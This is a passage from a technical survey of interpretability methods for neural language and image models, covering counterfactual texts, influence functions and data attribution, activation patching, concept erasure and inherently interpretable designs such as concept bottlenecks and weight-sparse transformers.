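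A search like this has to start again for every input. *DiffMask*, which De Cao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, instead trains a small network to choose the words. The network reads the hidden layers of the model under study and, for each token, sets a gate that either lets the token through or masks it. It is trained to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same. During training, the gates are random in a way that still lets gradients pass through them. Once trained, the network can propose a mask without a new search. In De Cao and colleagues' tests, DiffMask was more faithful than integrated gradients and several other methods, but only on synthetic tasks where they knew the correct answer.

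### Replacing content instead of deleting it

Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data. A *counterfactual text* avoids much of this problem because it changes the original's content but still reads like a normal text, as when "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is not so great".

Counterfactual texts resemble *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. An adversarial example should mean the same as the original, as when "great" becomes "Great", so the correct label stays the same and a different prediction is an error. A counterfactual text should differ in meaning, which may also change the correct label. A different prediction may therefore be correct, and it shows what the model responds to.

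People write the most reliable counterfactual texts, but their work is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models. They commonly ask the model for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's label. *iFlip* (2026) repeats this request with feedback after each attempt and compares the results with those of three other systems on film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs. Researchers often judge the edits by how many change the label and how similar the edited texts are to the originals. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that both measures only approximate a counterfactual's quality. A small edit that flips the label shows one way to change the decision, but there may be many others.

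### Measuring the effect of a concept

Counterfactual texts can also change a property that no single word carries, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review. For one text, the effect of the concept on the model is

effect = f(x̃) − f(x)

where x̃ is the text as it would have been with a different value for the concept. For a classifier, this is a list of changes in probability, one for each class. Averaging over many texts gives a global explanation.

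CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, provides reference values for these effects. For the benchmark, people edited real restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The reference effect is the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts, and an explanation method has to estimate it without seeing the human edit.

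*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses CEBaB to compare two approaches. In the first, a language model rewrites a review to change one concept and keep the others. In the second, called *matching*, a program searches existing reviews for a similar one in which the concept has the desired value. Matching uses nearest neighbours as substitutes for counterfactuals rather than as precedents.

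Averaged over five models, the error was 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples and 0.30 with three examples. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best of the matching methods had an error of 0.52, and a random match had an error of 0.66. But matching was up to 1,000 times faster, and averaging ten matches reduced its error to 0.46.

Gat and colleagues also proposed *order-faithfulness* as a minimum requirement for any explanation method. If a method ranks one concept above another, the first must actually have the larger effect. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement if the approximate texts produce, on average, the same prediction as a true change to the concept would. Whether a language model's edits meet that condition has to be tested.

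Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, doubted this because CEBaB's reference effects come from human edits, so a language model can do well by editing as people do. The success of the small model trained on such edits fits this objection. They built a benchmark that controls how each text is generated. Equations specify how some concepts affect others and determine the values of at least eight concepts. GPT-4o then writes a text from those values, an invented persona and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template. GPT-4o's output is deterministic, so no other random variation enters.

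The three data sets concern violence against nurses, disease detection and the screening of job applicants, and their texts average over 300 words. These are the results across five models. "Correct order" is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
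| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The ranking is the reverse of Gat and colleagues', and generated counterfactuals ordered the effects about as well as chance. Toker and colleagues think this is because an edit can be convincing without following the process that produced the text. In their job data, for instance, gender affects an applicant's education and work experience, so a language model that changes the gender has to guess how these would change.

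The benchmark may overstate how well matching works, though, because the texts available for matching came from the same equations and the same writer as the test texts. That would rarely happen outside an experiment. The best matching method was also most accurate for a classifier trained on the same task as the matching network, with an error of 0.16. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the error was 0.48.

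These errors could matter in an audit. Measured by the reference effects, work experience, education and race influenced GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants the most. Neither the best matching method nor the generated counterfactuals ranked race in the top three.

### Cost, single examples and hindsight

Counterfactual methods need many runs of the model. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 altered copies of the input, but about 10 minutes to explain one by an image network. Hardware has since improved, but running a large language model thousands of times per explanation still takes a lot of computation. Learned masks and matching do most of the computation in advance, which saves computation overall only if someone wants many explanations.

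Lyu and colleagues also report the objection that an intervention often reveals something about one example but little about the model in general. Anchors partly address this because each one specifies which inputs it applies to, and average concept effects are global by design. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues addressed it by choosing several examples whose explanations together cover the most important words.

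They tested this with two classifiers that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0). It had learned to use words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, almost all of them atheist posts. People without training in machine learning saw explanations of six posts and usually picked the classifier that did better on the websites. They did so more often when the method chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. A few local explanations can therefore expose a general fault, at least when the fault is visible in the words.

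*Hindsight bias*, which De Cao and colleagues described, is harder to avoid. It is the mistake of concluding that a model didn't use part of the input because removing that part leaves the output unchanged. Suppose a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. If we mask everything except that phrase, the model will select it again, since nothing else is left. A method that looks for a sufficient set of words would then mark the rest of the paragraph as unimportant, even though the model may have needed it to identify the answer.

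DiffMask is meant to avoid this by computing its gates from the model's hidden layers, so that it drops a token only when the model's representations indicate that the token isn't needed. For one question, DiffMask could discard "Santa Clara Marriott" as irrelevant only after the text had passed through 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. De Cao and colleagues take this as the point at which the model has worked out that the phrase is irrelevant. But the network that sets the gates is a trained classifier that reads representations, much like a probe, so it could detect signs of irrelevance that the model encodes but doesn't use.

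## Intervening on training data and inside the model

Deleting a word from a review and rerunning the classifier tests whether the word affected the prediction. The same kind of test works for training examples and parts of the network. An analyst can remove a training example or change an internal state and check whether the prediction changes, instead of only looking at similar examples or internal states.

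### Estimating the effect of a training example

Finding out what a model would have predicted without a particular training example requires a new training run for each example. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them for small linear models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

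Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over n examples. Instead of removing an example z outright, we can imagine making it count very slightly more in the average. The best weights then shift a little. The gradient of the loss on z shows which way z pulls the weights, and how hard. The *Hessian* H, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, shows how quickly the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their best values. Multiplying the pull by the inverse of H gives the shift in the weights, and multiplying that by the gradient of the test loss gives the effect on the test case:

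I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z lowers its weight in the average by 1/n, so the test loss should change by about −I/n. If −I/n is positive, the model does worse without z.

For example, a model might predict the same number θ for every input, with the loss ½(θ − y)² for a true value y. Its 100 training values average 4, so training sets θ to 4. One training value is 10, and the test value is 5. The gradients are 4 − 10 = −6 for that training value and 4 − 5 = −1 for the test value, and H is 1. The influence is −(−1) × 1 × (−6) = −6, so removing the 10 should raise the test loss by 6/100 = 0.06. Retraining without it gives θ of about 3.94 and raises the test loss by 0.062.

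Similarity search leaves out two parts of this calculation. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and hardly affects the weights, however similar it is to the test case. The effect also depends on whether the rest of the training data constrains the weights. As a result, influential examples can be surprising. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognize a certain fish were of dogs. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made it less likely to recognize a test image of a 7. So influence functions aren't necessarily unfaithful because they score low on Hanawa and colleagues' class test, which requires the top match to share the predicted class.

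Koh and Liang also used the method to find the cause of a model's errors. They trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 young children in the data, 3 had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The problem wasn't apparent from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences for one misclassified child, the 4 remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list.

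In another experiment, the researchers used influence estimates to choose an imperceptible change to a single training image that would make the dog-and-fish classifier get a chosen test image wrong. After retraining, this worked for 335 of 591 test images. This is good evidence that the estimates track a real causal effect, although they retrained only the last layer and had just 1,800 training images, so each image had a large effect on the model.

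### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights, and Koh and Liang's estimates for that model closely matched the effects of removing examples and retraining. Neural networks usually violate both. The estimates for one image network still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes, but that network had only about 2,600 weights.

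In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time and continued training from the existing weights. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss.

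| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

These networks were all trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. In a small network for classifying flowers, dropping the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. For ResNet18 on the photographs, however, dropping it improved the results for the image with the highest loss. A user who doesn't retrain therefore has no simple way to tell whether the estimates for a particular prediction are reliable.

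On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Retraining was part of the problem. One image in a million hardly affects the model, but two more passes through the training set with no image removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. Retraining from a new random start, or for more steps, changes a network for reasons unrelated to the missing example. They define another target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), which is roughly how the trained model would change if we reduced the weight of one example in the loss while keeping the model's predictions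 and parameters close to their current values. Influence estimates match the PBRF well on a wide range of tasks. For most of the networks tested, the remaining error is at most a tenth of the gap between the PBRF and retraining.

This justifies the calculation more than its use as an explanation. An accurate estimate of the PBRF doesn't establish whether the model would have answered differently if it had been retrained without an example. It may still be enough for finding mislabelled examples, which is one of the uses Bae and colleagues consider.

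*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, using EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. The researchers checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than against retraining. They studied models before fine-tuning, so their results concern how a model became able to give a response, not why the finished assistant chose it. The patterns of influence varied a lot with model size, so a small model's influential examples may not explain a large one's behaviour.

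### Predicting the result of retraining

Other methods directly estimate the result of retraining on different data. *Datamodels* apply LIME's idea to the training data. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output for one test case from which examples each subset contained. The coefficients are the examples' importance scores. *TRAK* avoids most of the retraining by approximating the trained model with a linear one, compressing its gradients and averaging over a few models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), TRAK attributes predictions about as well as datamodels do, with much less computation.

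*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) returns to influence functions but computes them exactly. It starts from the test loss and works backwards through every training step, adding up how much that loss depends on the weight given to each example at each step. It also fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so it can estimate what this particular model would have done with different training data, instead of what such models would do on average.

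In the standard test, researchers remove a random group of training examples, retrain the model and record the loss on a test case. They repeat this with many groups, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For an image network with 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

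The method is slow because it needs a separate backward pass through training for every prediction, and each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to modify theirs. Its estimates get worse as more data is removed because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full training set.

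Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On the same kind of image network, it scored 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. On a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it scored above 0.99 at both levels. They also tried to explain 500 predictions with far fewer backward passes by measuring combinations of predictions. With 100 passes and 1 percent of the data removed, their better method scored 0.45 on images and 0.55 on stories. Accurate estimates are therefore possible, but so far they require more computation than all but a few users would spend on one explanation.

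High scores on this test also don't mean that any single example was important. One percent of the image data is 500 pictures, and the test measures whether their estimated effects add up correctly. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies models that learn by trial and error, notes that removing a single record often barely changes the final behaviour, while retraining by itself adds a lot of variation. Its tests remove groups of 4,096 records.

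Redundancy also hides the importance of training examples. If the training data contains two copies of an example, removing either one leaves the other, as with "mediocre" and "bad". Zhang and colleagues describe *Data Shapley*, which applies Shapley values to training examples, but an exact calculation would require training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n examples.

### Causal mediation

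The simplest intervention inside the network is to set one neuron to zero and measure the change in the output. *Causal mediation analysis* measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component, called the *mediator*. Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model.

The prompt "The nurse said that" illustrates their approach. A biased model may give "she" a much higher probability than "he" as the next word. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the two probabilities, and this change is the *total effect* of the word. To measure the *indirect effect* through one neuron, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives the neuron the value it had for "man", then lets the model compute the rest. If "he" becomes nearly as probable as it was after "man", most of the effect can pass through that neuron. To measure the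 *direct effect*, the researcher changes the word to "man" but holds the neuron at its value for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues found that the bias was concentrated in a fairly small proportion of neurons, especially in the middle layers. Their experiment shows that changing those neurons changes the pronoun, which a successful probe would not show. However, they changed one neuron at a time, so they could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2022 method by De Cao and colleagues that searches for small groups of neurons instead. Of the four mediation studies Lyu and colleagues discuss, only this one reports an empirical test of faithfulness.

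### Activation patching

*Activation patching* applies the same idea to any part of a network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer's representation of one token. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher stores its internal values.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the prompt is different, for example "The Colosseum is in the city of".
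3. In the *patched run*, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one part's value with the stored value from the clean run.

The researcher might measure the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If this is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the share of the effect that the part restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

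Restoring this one part's clean value therefore recovers half of the difference between the two prompts' outputs. The shares recovered by different parts can add up to more than one, so they don't measure how much each part contributes to the total. For example, if information passes through an early layer and then a later one, patching either may restore the whole effect.

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether a part is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the model needs that part. If either of two attention heads can supply "Paris", the first test identifies both heads, but the second misses them because when one is corrupted, the other still supplies the answer.

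The result also depends on the pair of prompts. These two differ in the landmark but share the request for a city, so patching can't find the parts that detect the request. Using a value from a real prompt is better than setting it to zero in one respect, because the network may never encounter a zero there in normal use. Testing every part separately takes many runs, so *attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the results with fewer runs.

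### Erasing a concept

A concept such as a word's part of speech may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also try to remove it from the representation as a whole. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a procedure called *iterative null-space projection*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations. Its weights define a direction w, scaled here to length 1.
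2. Remove the part of each representation h that lies along this direction, which leaves h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until no linear classifier can predict the concept.

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the first round leaves (0, 4). The model then continues from the altered representations. If its predictions change a lot, this suggests that it was using the concept. A related method, *CausalLM*, removes the concept by training the model further to produce representations from which a classifier cannot identify that concept.

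The erasure can remove too little, which makes the conclusion unreliable. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in which neither kind of method could guarantee complete removal. For example, a concept could survive the procedure above if it depended on whether two numbers have the same sign. A linear classifier might not detect it, but the network's later layers could. The predictions would stay the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the concept.

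Erasure can also remove too much. Kumar and colleagues found that both kinds of method may destroy other features the task requires. For instance, if reviewers mention the acting mainly to praise it, a classifier for "mentions the acting" will partly learn to detect praise. Erasing the direction it learned would change the predicted rating even if the model had never used mentions of the acting. Lyu and colleagues more broadly question erasing something as basic as syntax, since it isn't clear whether a model without any syntax is still a language model.

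### Flipping a concept

*AlterRep*, which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes a concept's value instead of erasing the concept. In the two-number example, subtracting the component along w twice, as h − 2(w·h)w, turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). The classifier would then assign the opposite value, and the rest of the representation stays the same.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study how models choose verbs. In "The man that they see ___ here", the missing verb should be "is" to agree with "man", but "they" is closer and sits inside the relative clause "that they see". The researchers found directions that indicate whether a word is inside such a clause, then changed the missing verb's representation so that it appeared to be inside. The probability of "are" rose significantly relative to that of "is", as we would expect if the model now matched the verb with "they".

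This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy after erasure. Damage to the representation could make the model worse in many ways, but there is no obvious reason it would shift its predictions toward the verb that fits the altered structure. The altered representation may still be one that no real sentence produces, because the other words still indicate that the verb is outside the clause.

Tucker, Qian and Levy reduced this problem with ambiguous sentences such as "I saw the boy and the girl ___ tall". The verb is singular if a new clause starts at "the girl", and plural if the boy and the girl are both tall. Both structures fit the words, so switching between them creates no conflict. They again found that the model's choice of verb followed the structure they had imposed. Lyu and colleagues note that this study didn't separately evaluate its method's faithfulness.

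### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also mislead when another part of the network takes over its work. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a second head adds nothing while the first is active but 2.8 once the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the score by only 0.2, so that head would seem almost irrelevant even though it supplied the answer in the original run.

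This happens in real models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name, and the model still performed well. A 2023 study of a larger language model found a similar response between layers and called it the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical creature that grew new heads.

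A small drop correctly indicates that the model can work without the first head, but it is misleading if we want to know how the model produced this particular answer. For that, researchers can measure the first head's contribution to the output while holding later components at their original values, or they can disable the likely substitutes as well. Disabling substitutes requires knowing which components to look for, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

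### Benchmarking the search for components

Researchers have also begun to compare methods for finding important components by testing them on the same tasks. Mueller and colleagues published the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* in 2025, with four tasks and five language models. One part tests whether a method can find a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections responsible for the model's behaviour on a task. The methods that did best on this part either estimate the effects of patching from gradients or learn which connections to keep.

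The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the digit carried in an addition. *Distributed alignment search* did best on this part. It learns a set of directions by swapping values between inputs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

That result is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix together. However, researchers specify which value distributed alignment search should look for, and it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses to score it, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the task. The comparison therefore shows which method is better at locating a value researchers have already thought of, but it is weaker evidence about which would help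 them discover one they hadn't expected.

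## Models whose structure is the explanation

All the methods so far are attempts to work out how an already trained network reached a prediction. Some researchers prefer to build models whose workings people can read directly.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, require models whose structure is the explanation. She treats a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but one that agrees with it 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and we don't know which people those are.

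A model that imitates another can match all of its predictions and still explain them unfaithfully. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the available data. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then fit most predictions, even though race is not an input to the model. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

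This argument works best against methods like LIME, which fit a simpler model. A deletion test runs the original model on an altered text, so it can still mislead readers, but not by imitating the model badly. Rudin's other complaint, which applies to more methods, is that knowing which parts of an input a network used doesn't tell us how it used them. She shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical heat maps, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

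Her preferred alternative for predicting rearrest is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

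On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. (If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries independently, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain an error.) CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Testing every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical results to exclude most of them without testing them.

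The rules are the whole computation, so they are a completely faithful explanation. It is less certain that such models exist for harder tasks. Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that this set of models, which she calls the *Rashomon set*, probably includes a simple one if it is large enough. Her evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful features. In a project on New York's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1 percent. Readable models revealed problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the results more than changing algorithms did.

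Text is harder, because short rules about individual words would misread "not bad". Rudin accepts that images need neural networks too, but wants to redesign the networks so that people can follow how they reach a prediction. Madsen and colleagues object that such designs usually constrain only one part of the network and leave ordinary, unreadable layers around it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers used to call attention inherently interpretable, until experiments cast doubt on that claim.

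### Prototypes and named concepts

A *prototype network* classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. In the version Rudin describes, the network might compare a bird's head, throat and feathers with those of typical clay-coloured sparrows. Its score for "clay-coloured sparrow" is a weighted sum of the similarities. If the head has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it adds 1.8 to the score, and a throat with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1 adds 0.5.

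A prototype network computes its prediction from these similarities, whereas an ordinary classifier's nearest neighbours only illustrate its prediction. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were derived from, though harder to train. But ordinary layers compute the similarities, so a person who sees two matching throats may assume that they matched because of their markings, when the lighting may have been the reason.

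*Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, replace the prototypes with concepts that people name in advance. One part of the model estimates a value for each concept, and another predicts the label from those values alone. For a film review, the concepts might be "praises the acting" and "praises the plot". A user who disagrees with a value can correct it and see whether the label changes.

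The label can depend only on the concept values, but these may contain more information than their names suggest, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose two reviews both praise the acting, but only one is positive overall. The model could give "praises the acting" a value of 0.91 for the positive review and 0.89 for the negative one, then answer "positive" whenever the value exceeds 0.90. Both values correctly indicate praise for the acting, but the small difference between them determines the label.

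Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would close this channel, but it may reduce accuracy, since a list of concepts seldom covers everything relevant to the label. Rounding also can't ensure that the model detects a concept for the right reason. For example, the model might detect praise for the acting from the names of popular actors.

Developers have since added concept layers to language models. A fixed list of concepts can be enough to classify text, but it can't determine every next word in a paragraph, so models that generate text may also need unnamed features. The named concepts then explain only part of each word's score. Because the unnamed features can also carry information about the named concepts, changing a named concept may not change the output as expected.

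### Selecting the words first

*Rationale models* apply a similar restriction to the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed one in 2016 with two networks. An *extractor* reads the whole text and selects some of the words, called the *rationale*, and a *predictor* sees only those words. The training loss rewards correct predictions and short rationales with few gaps:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

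Because gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, Lei and his co-authors trained the extractor by reinforcement learning, which rewards selections that give good results. Later researchers either made the selection differentiable or used a post-hoc method to choose the words.

The predictor can't use a word it never receives, but the extractor reads the whole input and can encode the answer in its choice of words. For example, it could select one word from every positive review and two from every negative one, and the predictor would only have to count them. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 article in which Jacovi and Goldberg confirmed that such "trojan" explanations occur in practice.

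A rationale can have the same problem even when it looks sensible. If a review contains both "great acting" and "dull plot", the extractor can select "dull", which makes the predictor's task easy. The extractor has then already decided which phrase mattered more, and the rationale doesn't explain how.

Lyu and colleagues add that small edits that preserve a text's meaning can change the rationale, and that even users with advanced knowledge of machine learning find rationales hard to understand. The approach also doesn't suit some tasks. A few words may be enough to judge a review, but deciding whether one sentence follows from another usually depends on how all the words fit together.

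### Modules that should do what their names say

*Neural module networks* divide reasoning into steps. For the question "Are there more donuts than bagels in the image?", the model generates a program such as compare(count(donuts), count(bagels)). Each operation is a *module*, usually a small neural network, and the modules run in the order the program specifies.

The design guarantees the order in which the modules run, but often not that each module does its intended job. Developers typically train all the modules together, using only the correct final answers. The compare module could therefore learn to answer the question on its own while the count modules produce meaningless numbers.

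*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules do the jobs they are named for. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds all the dogs, filters for the black ones and checks whether the two counts are equal. One network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed a dog because it was also doing part of the filter module's work.

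To measure the problem, experts marked the objects that each module should have found in 536 examples. The table compares their marks with the modules' outputs. The best possible agreement was 0.89 because the modules could choose only from boxes that an object detector had proposed.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
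| Modules, with a simple counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simple counter, find and filter trained on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module seeing only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter had access to the image's visual features, so it could count correctly even when the find module's output was useless. The simple counter received only the boxes the earlier modules had chosen and how they overlapped, so those modules had to do more of their intended work. Hiding the other words helped because the find module had been using them. When it was supposed to find llamas, it apparently searched for llamas that were eating and found none.

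The remedies lowered accuracy on images by 2.5 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues conclude from this study that improving faithfulness lowers accuracy, but the results for text are mixed. On questions about written passages, training some modules on intermediate answers reduced the error in the modules' outputs from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the score for final answers from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100. In another version, removing a module that could answer questions directly reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the score from 63.5 to 60.8.

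Comparing modules with human labels wrongly counts ordinary errors as unfaithfulness. Agreement was 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, perhaps because safety pins were rare in the find module's training data. Even if a module always finds the right objects, its output doesn't show how it recognizes them.

### Programs that an interpreter runs

Ordinary software can replace the trained modules. In *Program-Aided Language Models* (PAL), a language model translates a question into a Python program, and a standard interpreter runs it. *Faithful CoT*, by Lyu and colleagues, adds plain-language comments between the steps of the program.

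For example, a question might ask how many eggs are left if someone buys 3 boxes of 12 and breaks 5. The model writes 3 × 12 − 5, and the interpreter returns 31. The answer must follow from the program, whereas a model that reasons in ordinary sentences may give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. According to Lyu and colleagues, PAL is also much more accurate than such written reasoning on many arithmetic and symbolic tasks.

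But the program doesn't explain why the model wrote it. A model that had already worked out the answer could write a program that only prints 31, and the interpreter would run it just as faithfully. The approach also helps less when the difficult step is a judgement. A program could add up the points for a film and subtract those against it, but the language model would still have to decide what counted as a point.

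### Transformers with few connections

A more radical approach simplifies the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

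To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping its error on the task below a limit. They replaced each removed part's activity with its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models with the same general performance.

One circuit with only nine connections determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals, one for whether a token is an opening quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was removed, but it did far worse when only the circuit was removed. These tests are much better evidence than the coloured text for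 the LSTM's quotation neuron.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model decides whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

However, the extracted circuit is a simplified copy of the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on English text and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tried to extract a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95 percent accurate, even though the model had no reason to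 have learned the task. A sensible task about pronouns needed about 10 parts.

Another test used sentences such as "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". In all the examples used to find the circuits, the two people had different genders, so choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to Leo's also worked. When both people had the same gender, the complete model chose correctly 81 percent of the time, but many of the extracted circuits nearly always failed because they relied on this shortcut, which the complete model wasn't using.

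Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori also replaced removed parts with zeros instead of averages, which made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. The results therefore don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked against the complete model, but they show why such checks are necessary.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without first choosing a task. For each sampled weight, they set it to zero, found where in a text the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little.

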